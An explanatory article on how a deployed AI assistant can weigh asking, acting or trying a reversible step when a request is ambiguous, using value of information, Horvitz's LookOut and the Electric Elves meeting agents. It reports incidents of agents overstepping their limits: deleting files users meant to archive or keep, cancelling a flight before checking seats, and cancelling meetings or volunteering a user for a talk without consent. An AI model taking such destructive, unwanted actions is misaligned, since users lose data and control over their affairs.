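# When a Deployed Assistant Should Take Actions to Learn What Its User Wants

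## The choice between asking, acting and trying

People seldom put everything they want into a request, so an AI assistant can often read a request in more than one way. It can then ask the user what they meant, act on the most likely reading, or take a step partly to see how the user responds. Each option may give the assistant information, but each also has a drawback. A question takes up the user's time, while a wrong action can do lasting damage, or almost none if it is easy to reverse. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, compares these options using the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing an action after learning something instead of before.

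### What assistants do and what users leave unsaid

The choice mattered less when assistants only produced text, since a user could throw away a wrong draft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes newer systems, called AI agents, that pursue goals users often state in natural language and use software tools to act on the world with much less human oversight. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for such agents and sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, for example by editing files, sending emails or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Stein inferred use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool. About 90% of the downloads were for software work, so the figures describe programmers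 better than other users.

Products for a wider public can now do the same things. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), since July 2026 its assistant Claude has been able to send email and to create and update files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services, once an administrator has switched these functions on. Meta announced its own agent, Muse, in September 2026. According to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*, it books travel, fills in forms and keeps working after the user closes the app, but it can ask for approval before it sends an email or buys something. Stripe, which handles the payments, has users approve each total in the chat. An assistant is "deployed" when it works in this way for real users, on their own files and accounts.

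Users of these systems still write short requests. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Book a flight to London", which leaves out the budget, the departure time and the user's tolerance for layovers. An assistant can't work these out just by being good at booking flights. Requests are short partly because assistants now accept ordinary language, which is far easier for the user but much less exact. Older planning programs, as *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues) notes, took goals as lists of logical conditions, which were precise but unnatural to write.

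Users do not have some of the information that their requests leave out. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, followed three junior researchers for two weeks as they used an agent that searches the literature and writes reports. The team identified 203 cases where a researcher reworded a query after seeing an answer, and in 176 of them the last version contained information missing from the first. Researchers had left out the scope of the question (a period, a place, a population) in 45% of those 176 cases, the right technical term in 37%, and their preferences about the answer in 33%. Three people are a small sample, and a person who rewords a query has usually found something lacking in it, so the proportion of all queries that leave out such information is probably lower. The researchers may also have worked out some of the additions only after reading the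 first answer.

Users also leave out details they know. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which annotators had a complete instruction to convey through a chat window and conveyed all of it only 34% of the time.

What the user omits also affects how soon anyone notices the omission. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks, made the goal, context or constraints of each one vague or left them out, and ran five models on every version. When the goal was vague or missing, the share of completed tasks fell by 57 percentage points, in part because some runs stopped to request information. When the constraints were vague or missing, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. Users may therefore take longer to notice a missing constraint than a missing goal, because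 the assistant tends to finish the task and break the constraint rather than stall.

The choice between asking, acting and trying concerns errors in which the assistant competently does something the user did not want. In other mishaps, the instruction is clear enough and the agent fails to carry it out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including cases where the user asked an agent to archive files and it deleted them. In a February 2026 case in the AI Incident Database, an investor alleged that he asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to organise a desktop and delete temporary Office files, and it deleted a folder with some 15 years of family photos. (He later reported that Apple's support staff had helped to recover them.) Asking about the user's wishes would have helped little in these cases.

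### Four ways to learn an intent

The intent, written θ (the Greek letter theta), is what the user wants in the case at hand. The user knows it at least in part, but the assistant does not. Suppose that a user says "clear the old project files out of the shared folder", meaning either to delete the files or to archive them, that is, move them to storage where people can still open them. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) gave a popular open-source agent a similar request, "Delete the large files that are causing lag", because it has several reasonable readings, some of which would destroy far more than others.

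The assistant can **watch**. It can look through the folder, check what happened to earlier projects, and read the user's past instructions, all without changing a file or taking up anyone's time. How people leave things is evidence of what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the example of shoes in a neat row by a door. Somebody took the trouble to line them up, so a household robot can infer that it should not kick them about. Such context can make a question unnecessary. If a researcher wants the top papers by "Peter Clark", a name that many authors share, Bansal and colleagues suggest that an assistant pick the Peter Clark whom the researcher has cited before. But watching may provide little evidence, or evidence that fits both intents equally well.

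The assistant can **ask**, "Should I archive these files or delete them?" A clear answer settles the matter, but asking interrupts the user and delays the work. A request for approval is a narrower question. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate program in Muse, called Sentinel, that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes, or passes it to the user for a decision. If the user refuses, that rules out one action but may not reveal which action the user would have preferred.

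It can **act and take corrections**. The assistant archives the files and tells the user, who can reply if they wanted the files deleted instead. Most research on clarifying questions leaves this option out because it assumes that the conversation ends once the assistant acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and lets the user either accept the result or correct it. The assistant can then learn from the user's silence too. Jeon and colleagues similarly treat a person's decision not to switch a robot off as a choice the robot can learn from. This holds only if the person was paying attention, which is a lot to assume of a busy user with a shared folder.

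The assistant can also **try and undo**. It takes a step that it can reverse exactly with the means it already has, at least partly as a test. It might move the files to a holding area, show the user the emptied folder, and put everything back if the user objects. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that supports this by holding an agent's changes in a staging area, with the original files intact, until the user commits them. Even if the undo is perfect, a colleague who needs a file from a shared folder during the trial will not find it.

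An agent can try a step only if a way to undo it already exists, and agents do not always check for one first. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how leading models handled a request to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The models cancelled the booking, learned that no suitable seat was available, and only then told the user, who was left without a flight. Searching for free seats before cancelling would have given them the same information without changing anything.

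Jeon and colleagues showed how to treat answers, corrections, silences and tidy shoes as the same kind of evidence. Each is a choice that a person makes, knowingly or not, from a set of options, and a person is more likely to choose an option that serves what they want. In their model, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × reward), where the reward is how well the choice serves the person's intent and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, the person chooses at random and the assistant learns nothing from the choice, but when β is high, one choice can make the assistant almost certain of the intent. To use the model, the assistant must know which options the person had. If it thinks the user saw its report and said nothing, when in fact the user never opened the report, it will mistake the silence for approval.

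Learning from stored preference data differs from learning during a task. Before release, developers train a model on records of which answers people preferred. Bansal and colleagues observe that one common method, direct preference optimisation, fits the model to aggregate preferences and may miss what an individual needs. An assistant can learn from such training what people usually mean by "clear out", but not what this user means today. The people who supplied the stored judgements finished their work long ago, and none of their files were at stake. When the assistant learns during a task, its questions interrupt the user and its trials move the user's files. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts training on human feedback with the assistance game, a model in which user and assistant share one reward function that only the user knows.

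### Belief and expected utility in the shared folder

To compare the options, the assistant needs to estimate how likely each intent is. Its belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible intents, which add up to 1. Suppose the words "clear out" at first suggest deletion slightly more than archiving, so the belief is 0.4 for archive and 0.6 for delete. The assistant then looks in the folder and finds a subfolder named "Archive" with projects from earlier years.

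Bayes' rule states how the belief should change. For each intent, the assistant multiplies the old probability by the chance of seeing this evidence if that intent were the true one, and then rescales the results so that they again add up to 1. In symbols,

new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × P(evidence | θ),

where b is the belief and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that such a subfolder turns up in 35% of the cases where a user wants files archived and in 10% of the cases where a user wants them deleted. The products are 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 and 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06, and the new probability of archive is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.06) = 0.7. Delete gets the remaining 0.3.

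How far the belief shifts depends on the ratio between the two percentages. If the subfolder had been equally common in both cases, the belief would have stayed at 0.4 and 0.6, however striking the discovery. The rule also moves probability only among the intents on the assistant's list. If the user wants the files handed over to another team, and that intent is not on the list, no amount of evidence about archiving and deleting will reveal it.

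The belief does not yet say what to do, because some mistakes are much worse than others. A payoff, or utility, expresses how good an action is for the user given the intent:

| Action | User wants archive (0.7) | User wants delete (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Archive the files | 10 | 4 |
| Delete the files | −90 | 10 |

The right action scores 10 under either intent. Archiving files that the user wanted to delete still scores 4, since the folder is clear and only the unwanted copies remain. Deleting files that the user wanted to keep scores −90, assuming nobody has a backup. That assumption is plausible. Among the reports Zhong and colleagues collected that show whether the user could recover from the harm, 40% describe harm that was beyond full recovery. (People post about disasters more readily than about near misses, so the rate among all such mistakes is probably lower.) The units are arbitrary,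 and doubling every number in the table would change no decision. The relative sizes of the gaps matter, and any penalty for asking must be in the same units for a comparison to make sense.

The expected utility of an action is its payoff averaged over the possible intents, with the belief as the weights. Dong and colleagues write it as

EU(a | b) = Σ b(θ) U(θ, a),

where a is the action, U is the payoff and the sum runs over every intent on the list. For the shared folder this gives:

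- Archive: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2
- Delete: 0.7 × (−90) + 0.3 × 10 = −60

If the assistant has to act on what it knows now, it should archive the files, even though there is a 30% chance the user wants something else.

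## What information about the user is worth

Archiving the files without asking has an expected utility of 8.2. If the assistant first asks whether to archive or delete them and gets a clear answer, it will take the right action, which has a utility of 10. The answer is therefore worth 10 − 8.2 = 1.8, before subtracting the user's effort in giving it.

### The gain from an answer and the cost of asking

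This way of valuing information became a standard tool in the 1960s. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer worked out what a statistical sample is worth before taking it. In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard used the example of a construction company that is bidding for a contract and could pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid. The most the company should pay is its expected profit if it can set its bid after hearing from the spy, minus its expected profit if it has to bid without knowing.

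Dong and colleagues apply the same subtraction to a question q that an assistant might ask:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b).

Here V(b) is the expected utility of the best action under the current belief b, y is a possible answer, and b_y is the belief after that answer. The sum runs over every answer the user might give, each weighted by its probability. The assistant should ask when VoI(q) is greater than the utility lost by asking. If asking about the shared folder lowers utility by 1, the assistant should ask, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 8.2. If asking lowers utility by 2, it should archive the files without asking, because 10 − 2 = 8 is less than 8.2.

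Subtracting a cost in this way assumes that the cost and the payoff add up, the case Raiffa and Schlaifer treat, but sometimes they don't. If the user takes a day to reply and the folder was needed that morning, the delay lowers the payoff of every action that follows, and the assistant has to put those lower payoffs into its table.

The figure of 1.8 comes only from cases in which the answer changes what the assistant does. The user has a 70% chance of saying "archive", which the assistant was going to do anyway. If the user instead says "delete", which has a 30% chance, the assistant switches from an action that scores 4 to one that scores 10. The gain is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. The payoff of −90 for deleting files that the user wanted to keep does not enter the calculation, since the assistant was not going to delete anything without asking.

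Without the archive option, the assistant can only delete the files or do nothing, which scores 0. Deleting still has an expected utility of −60, so without an answer the assistant does nothing. With an answer, it deletes the files in the 30% of cases where the user wants that, and scores 10. The answer is now worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the assistant should ask even if asking lowers its score by 2. Wrongly deleting the files is equally bad in both versions. A safe action that does fairly well whatever the user wants lowers the value of asking, even when the stakes are high.

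The stakes matter much more when the assistant believes the user probably wants the dangerous action. Let p be the probability that the user wants the files archived. Archiving then has an expected utility of 4 + 6p and deleting has one of 10 − 100p, so deleting is better only when p is below 6/106, or about 5.7%. An answer from the user raises expected utility by 6(1 − p) when p is above that point and by 100p when it is below. An assistant that is 85% sure the user wants archiving would gain 0.9 from an answer, and one that is 98% sure the user wants deletion would gain 2. If asking lowers utility by 1, only the second assistant should ask, even though it is more confident.

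### Value and information gain

Many systems choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, whatever the assistant will do with the answer. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ).

Entropy is 0 when the assistant is certain of the user's intent and 1 bit when two intents are equally likely. If their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, entropy is 0.88 bits. The information gain of a question is the expected fall in entropy, so with those probabilities, a clear answer to "archive or delete?" provides 0.88 bits.

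Suppose the assistant must also choose between two names for the folder that will hold the archived files. It thinks the user is equally likely to prefer either, and the right name adds 0.2 to the payoff. Asking about the name provides one bit of information, more than asking whether to archive or delete, so an assistant that maximises information gain would ask about the name first. But the answer is worth only 0.1, because the assistant can expect 0.1 from guessing and 0.2 from asking. The answer to the other question is worth 1.8.

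Even a question about the intent that matters can be worth nothing. Suppose the assistant could ask whether the project is finished. A "yes" (probability two thirds) would lower the probability that the user wants archiving to 0.6, and a "no" would raise it to 0.9. Asking would reduce entropy by about 0.08 bits on average, but archiving would remain the best action after either answer. Its expected utility would be 7.6 after a "yes" and 9.4 after a "no", which averages to 8.2, the same as without asking.

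In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), the statistician Dennis Lindley brought information gain into the design of experiments. He took the measure from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication and intended it for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than reach decisions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the value of information equals the information gain if the payoff is the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the true intent, and asking doesn't reduce the payoff. That payoff would suit an assistant whose whole job was to forecast what the user wants, but an assistant that has to clear a folder needs to be certain only about the things that affect how it should clear it.

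Some recent methods partly solve the problem. In *CLAIM* (2026), several language models answer the user's query, and the system groups the answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups. It then repeats this for each candidate question, with a simulated reply from the user added, and picks the question that lowers the entropy most. Two intents that lead to the same answer fall into one group, so a question that only tells them apart does little to lower the entropy. But entropy doesn't account for how bad each wrong answer is, and in the shared folder one mistake scores 4 and the other −90.

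How much this matters depends on the task. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared two versions of an assistant on ambiguous factual questions, one choosing by the value of information and the other by information gain, both with a penalty for messages. With a small language model, the value-of-information version reached its best correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The information-gain version asked up to 9 questions and stayed just below 0.54. When users could also correct a wrong answer, the information-gain version did slightly better, 0.58 against 0.57, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation instead of 3.6. The versions therefore differed mainly in how many questions they asked. A language model played the users, so the results do not show how soon real people would have lost patience. The task also had no equivalent of an irreversible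 deletion, where ignoring the payoffs would do more harm.

### Thresholds for doing nothing, asking and acting

If the payoffs are known in advance, an assistant can skip the full calculation, because the best choice depends only on how likely the user is to want help. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook that used this approach. When the user opened an e-mail, LookOut estimated the probability p that they wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment for the user to check.

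Horvitz first compares acting with doing nothing. Let B be the benefit of help that the user wants, meaning the payoff of acting minus that of doing nothing. Let H be the harm of help that the user does not want, meaning the payoff of doing nothing minus that of acting. Acting is better when

p × B > (1 − p) × H,

which holds when p is greater than H / (H + B). The more harm unwanted help does compared with the benefit of wanted help, the surer the assistant has to be.

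Asking adds a third option. Horvitz observes that a needless question is usually less bad than needless action, while a question before wanted help is usually worse than simply helping. Suppose the payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1, are these:

| Choice | Help wanted | Help not wanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1p |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.8p |

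If the assistant couldn't ask, it would act when p is above 1/1.8, or about 0.56. If it can ask, it should do nothing when p is below about 0.33, ask when p is between about 0.33 and 0.78, and act when p is above about 0.78. Doing nothing and asking are equally good at the lower threshold, where 1 − 0.8p = 0.7 + 0.1p, so p = 0.3/0.9. Asking and acting are equally good at the upper threshold, where 0.7 + 0.1p = p, so p = 0.7/0.9.

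This is the value-of-information rule in another form. After a clear reply, the assistant would always do the right thing and score 1. Asking scores 0.8 if the user wants help and 0.7 if they don't, so the question itself lowers the score by 0.2 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. At p = 0.5, the best choice without asking is to do nothing, which has an expected score of 0.6. The answer would raise that by 0.4, which is more than the 0.25 lost on average by asking, so the assistant should ask. If every question lowered the score by a further 0.2, the two thresholds would meet at p = 0.56 and asking would never be the best choice.

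The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted calendar window is less of a nuisance on a large screen. If that raised the payoff of unwanted action from 0 to 0.5, the threshold for acting would fall from 0.78 to 0.5. When the user is concentrating deeply on another task, an interruption does more harm, so the threshold rises. When the user is in a hurry, failing to give wanted help is worse, so LookOut should offer help at a lower probability that the user wants it. Users could enter their own payoffs or set the two thresholds directly.

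LookOut also had safer actions to fall back on. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Like archiving in the shared folder, showing the week works fairly well for several intents, so there is less need to ask. If LookOut did ask and the user ignored the question, it waited for a time that depended on p, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

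Even good thresholds can lead to bad decisions if the probability estimates are inaccurate. LookOut's estimates came from a program trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Relevant messages are presumably much rarer in an ordinary inbox, so the first estimates may have been too high. LookOut recorded whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, and used these records in later training to improve its estimates.

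How sure an assistant should be before it stops asking questions depends on the payoffs, so no single level of confidence is right for every task. Dong and colleagues tested assistants on two guessing games, where naming the right animal scored 1 and naming the right disease scored 10. Suppose that a wrong guess scores 0, and that one more question would reveal the answer but subtract 0.5 from the score. The assistant should then guess the animal once it is 50% sure, but should ask about the disease unless it is already 95% sure.

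### Why free information cannot lower expected utility

In the examples so far, the value of an answer has been positive or zero. The same is true of any answer that takes no time, money or effort to get. This result answers a question the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. A gambler could calculate a horse's chances from the identity of the jockey alone, or from everything known about the race. Ayer asked why the gambler should bet using the second calculation when both can be correct for the evidence they use.

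Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts how the statistician I. J. Good proved in a three-page note in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in the 1920s in notes he did not publish, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage had proved a form of the theorem in 1954.

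The proof has three steps, and the shared folder can illustrate each of them.

1. For any one action, expected utility is a straight-line function of the belief. Archiving gives 4 + 6p and deleting gives 10 − 100p.
2. The assistant picks the better action at each belief, so the value of its decision follows whichever line is higher. The maximum of several straight lines is convex, which means that a straight line drawn between any two points on it never passes below it. In the folder, the maximum starts at 10 when p = 0, drops to 4.3 where the lines cross, and climbs back to 10 when p = 1.
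3. Before the user answers, the assistant's possible later beliefs average out to its present belief, if it weights each by the probability of the answer that would produce it. Here a 70% chance of moving to p = 1 and a 30% chance of moving to p = 0 average to 0.7.

The expected utility with an answer therefore lies on a straight line between points on the curve, at or directly above the point for the present belief. For the folder, that line is flat at 10 and the curve is at 8.2 when p = 0.7, so the answer is worth the difference, 1.8. Skyrms draws the same picture for three actions in *The Value of Knowledge*.

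Good's own version uses only sums. Write U(θ, a) for the payoff and P(y | θ) for the probability of answer y given the intent. Then

Σ_y max_a Σ_θ b(θ) P(y | θ) U(θ, a) ≥ max_a Σ_y Σ_θ b(θ) P(y | θ) U(θ, a).

On the left, the assistant picks the best action for each answer separately. On the right, it has to pick one action to use after every answer. Since the probabilities P(y | θ) sum to 1 over all the answers, the right-hand side is the expected utility of acting now. Choosing separately cannot lower expected utility, because the assistant could still choose the same action each time. It raises expected utility unless a single action is best after every possible answer.

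The theorem applies to observation as well as to questions. Good argued that looking up evidence one already has is an observation, so a decision-maker should keep consulting the record as long as doing so takes practically no time or effort. For an assistant, the record includes the user's past instructions and the contents of the folder.

The theorem does not guarantee that more answers will help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested assistants in a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. One assistant always asked questions. Another weighed the value of each question and asked one-eleventh as many, but satisfied about as many preferences. With examples of other users' preferences to learn from, the selective assistant did about 6 percentage points better than the one that always asked, though that lead may come more from the examples than from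 asking fewer questions.

### Where the premises fail

The proof depends on several premises, and a deployed assistant can break each of them.

It assumes that asking changes only the assistant's beliefs. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed, and checks that it is dry by lighting it. The assumption also fails if a colleague starts working on the files an assistant was going to move while the assistant waits for a reply to its question.

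It assumes that the assistant reads the answer correctly and then acts on it. This assumption fails if the user replies "get rid of them", meaning only that the files should be moved out of the folder, and the assistant deletes them.

Even rare misreadings can do harm. Suppose that 5% of the time the assistant mistakes one answer for the other, but it treats every answer as certain. In 95% of cases it scores 10. In the remaining 5% it deletes files that the user wanted to keep or archives files that the user wanted to delete, for an average score of 0.7 × (−90) + 0.3 × 4 = −61.8. Its expected utility after asking is 9.5 − 3.1 = 6.4, so it would have done better to archive the files without asking. Asking breaks even at an error rate of about 2.5%.

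An assistant that knew its own error rate would not make this mistake. After hearing "delete", it would calculate that there was still an 11% chance that the user wanted archiving, and it would archive the files. The answer would then be worth nothing, but it would do no harm. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends Good's result to evidence that leaves the decision-maker uncertain what they have learned. The theorem therefore also covers vague replies such as "probably just keep them somewhere", provided that the assistant shifts its belief by the right amount.

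Good's theorem also assumes exact probabilities, whereas an assistant may have only a rough estimate from a language model. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not carry over to decision-makers whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes one reason, dilation, in which new information widens the range. Suppose an assistant knows that 70% of users who write "clear out" want their files archived. It then learns that this user works in the legal department, for which it has no separate figures, so the proportion there could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the assistant guards against the worst case, it now values archiving at only 4, so it asks the user instead, which reduces the payoff by 2 and leaves 8. If it had ignored the department, it would have archived the files without asking, for an expected payoff of 8.2.

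*When Ignorance is Bliss* finds that averaging over the range instead of assuming the worst can also lead to worse decisions than ignoring the information, even when every possibility gets equal weight.

The theorem also applies only to a single decision-maker. A user who knows how the assistant will use an answer can shape that answer to get the result they want, and when two players interact, extra information can leave both worse off.

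Finally, the proof assumes that asking the question takes no time or effort, which is false whenever a deployed assistant makes a busy person stop, read and reply.

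## What a question costs the person who is asked

Whether the assistant should ask about the shared folder depends on how much the question would burden this user, which nobody has measured. Reading the question and typing a reply take effort. A question can also interrupt people, delay work and change how carefully they check what the assistant does next.

### Kinds of cost

| Cost | Who bears it | How to measure it |
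|---|---|---|
| Effort of reading and answering | The user | Seconds spent on a reply, ratings of effort |
| Interruption | The user | Time taken to get back to the earlier task |
| Delay while the user is away | The user | Time until a reply, and what each hour of waiting costs |
| Delay to third parties | Colleagues, customers | The same, from their side |
| Lost trust | The user and the developer | Ratings, and whether people keep using the assistant |
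| Approval without reading | Anyone the action affects | The share of planted bad actions that users catch |

Effort is the easiest of these burdens to measure, and it is often small. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an assistant asked people two multiple-choice questions before it made a recommendation, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort.

How much an interruption disrupts a user depends on what they are doing, so LookOut needed more confidence to act while someone was concentrating. In interviews for *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), people who had worked with an assistant that offered help unprompted generally did not find it disruptive. But interviews record only how an interruption felt, and people may not notice how long they took to resume their earlier work.

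Delay can burden the user far more than the effort of answering. A reply may take ten seconds to type, but if the question arrives just after the user has gone home, the work stops until morning. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that when the company's programming agent has to request approval for every file it writes, the user can't start a large task and walk away. Other people may also be waiting for the work, and the assistant often has no way of knowing.

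### Electric Elves

A research group at the University of Southern California ran into the problems delay can cause when it let software agents manage its meetings. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the system, Electric Elves. Each of its ten regular users had a personal agent, named Friday, that could postpone a meeting if the user was running late, volunteer the user to give a talk, and order lunch. The agents reached people through their workstations, mobile phones and handheld computers. They ran around the clock from June to December 2000 and monitored nearly 700 meetings.

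Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday, but waiting for the user's answer might keep the other attendees waiting in the meeting room.

At first Friday learned rules from its user's choices. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program turned the replies into two decision trees, which are branching sets of if-then rules. One tree chose the action and the other chose whether to ask first. Early tests were promising. But when the rules told Friday to ask, it waited for a reply indefinitely, and the other attendees waited with it. The developers then added a time limit, so that Friday acted alone if the user had not answered within five minutes.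 Performance improved at first, but once the system was running all day and night it made some dramatic mistakes:

- One user's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
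- A fourth mistake came after another timeout, when Friday volunteered a user for a presentation he did not want to give.

The rules contained no estimate of how bad a wrong cancellation would be or how each further delay affected the other attendees. The time limit kept people from waiting indefinitely, but only by forcing Friday to guess when it had the least information.

Scerri and his colleagues replaced the rules with planning. Friday could now ask and wait for a set time, buy more time by postponing the meeting, or decide for itself, in any order and more than once. To compare these strategies, the designers needed to know how good the user's decision and Friday's own decision would be, how soon the user was likely to reply, and how the cost of waiting grew. If Friday asks, waits until time T and then decides alone, the expected utility is

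EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_user − W(t)] dt + (1 − F(T)) [Q_agent − W(T)].

Here P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and F(T) is the probability that the user has replied by time T. The two Qs are the expected quality of the user's decision and of Friday's, which this version of the formula treats as constant, and W(t) is the total cost of waiting until t. The integral covers the cases where the user replies by T, and the last term covers those where Friday has to decide.

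The assistant can use the same formula to set a deadline for its question about the shared folder. The user's decision is worth 10 and the assistant's own choice, archiving, is worth 8.2, so an answer is worth 1.8. Suppose that colleagues need the folder and that each hour of waiting loses 3. People at their workstations took five minutes on average to answer Friday, so the expected loss from delay would be 0.25, well below the value of an answer. People who had only a handheld computer took an hour on average, so the expected loss would be 3, and the assistant should archive the files without asking.

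A deadline would add nothing in either case, because the chance of a reply in the next minute and the loss from waiting that minute never change. Waiting is therefore as worthwhile later as it was at the start. A deadline helps when the hourly loss grows over time. Suppose it starts at zero and rises by 0.9 every hour, and the user again takes an hour on average to reply. The expected benefit of waiting is 1.8 an hour, and the hourly loss reaches 1.8 after two hours. The assistant should therefore ask, wait up to two hours, and archive the files if no reply has come. On average, this gains about 1.0 over archiving them at once.

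Arranging for more time makes the harm from waiting grow more slowly, but it has a drawback of its own. The assistant might, for example, tell colleagues that the folder will be ready tomorrow. Scerri and colleagues calculated that this is most worthwhile when the chance of a reply is moderate, because the extra time is unnecessary if the user is about to answer and does little good if the user is unlikely to answer at all.

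Friday computed its strategy with a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads from one state to others with known probabilities and each step brings a reward or a penalty. A state recorded who was in charge of the decision, whether the user had replied, where the user was, the time left before the meeting and whether Friday had already postponed it. Each meeting had 2,800 possible states. A standard algorithm, value iteration, starts with rough values for the states and repeatedly updates each one from the values of the states that could follow it. When the values settle, the best action in each state is the one with the highest expected total of rewards minus penalties. For one type of meeting, the resulting plan was to ask the user, wait, and postpone by 15 minutes if the user had still not replied or arrived. The designers gave a fourth postponement an infinite penalty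 so that Friday would never repeat the 50 small delays.

The team also calculated the expected utility of simple strategies in different situations:

| Situation | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 |

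The enormous losses come from an assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so their exact size means little. The last row is more informative because it shows that asking the user was worth nothing when a large group was waiting and the user was hard to reach, even though the user still knew the answer.

In the computed plans, Friday asked most often when the penalty for postponing the meeting was moderate. It had less reason to ask when the penalty was small, because a mistake hardly mattered, or when the penalty was very large, because Friday could safely leave the meeting time unchanged.

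After planning was added, the agents never repeated any of the four kinds of mistake. Most users had about half their meetings postponed or cancelled, and in most cases Friday made at least half of those changes without help. People came to rely on the system only after planning had replaced the learned rules, which suggests that bad actions had put them off more than questions had. The evidence is limited because the developers were among the users and there was no comparison group. One drawback of being asked less was that some people started arriving a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and moved the meeting.

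### Too many questions and bad questions

Electric Elves repeatedly asked its users the same few questions, and the users knew what those questions meant. The quality of a question matters more for search engines and shopping sites, because they ask strangers about almost anything.

People will tolerate many questions if the questions seem useful. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) reports an online experiment in which a system tried to find a product by asking participants about it. Participants answered between 11 and 21 questions on average, and 66% to 84% of them found the system helpful. Most continued until they reached the product, though some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Between 12% and 17% of the answers contradicted the description of the product the participant was looking for. That is well above the error rate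 of about 2.5% at which asking about the shared folder stops being worthwhile if the assistant trusts every answer.

Microsoft's search engine Bing has offered clarifying questions above its results. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) reports 16.6% less dissatisfaction in sessions where people used these questions than in Bing sessions overall. But the people who used a question may have been those who found it helpful, so the figure doesn't show how the questions affected everyone else.

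Controlled studies suggest that bad questions are worse than none. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found that both low-quality and middling questions did harm, and concluded that it may be better to let people search without such questions. In a related experiment with 89 participants, *Asking Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Sun and colleagues) varied the order in which good and bad questions appeared. When the task was to plan a holiday in Bellevue, Washington, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", followed by a list, while a bad one asked what the person would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

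Participants who had seen a bad question explored the search results less thoroughly afterwards, even when the next question was good. The bad question also lowered their satisfaction and worsened their results, though a good follow-up partly reversed both effects. People did best, and took less time, when the system showed only the good questions.

In these studies, a bad question was one that didn't address what the user wanted. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) also found that specific questions work better than generic ones. Language models have made these faults less common. In *AGENT-CQ*, Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that model-written questions score higher than human-written ones on several measures of quality, although language models also did the scoring.

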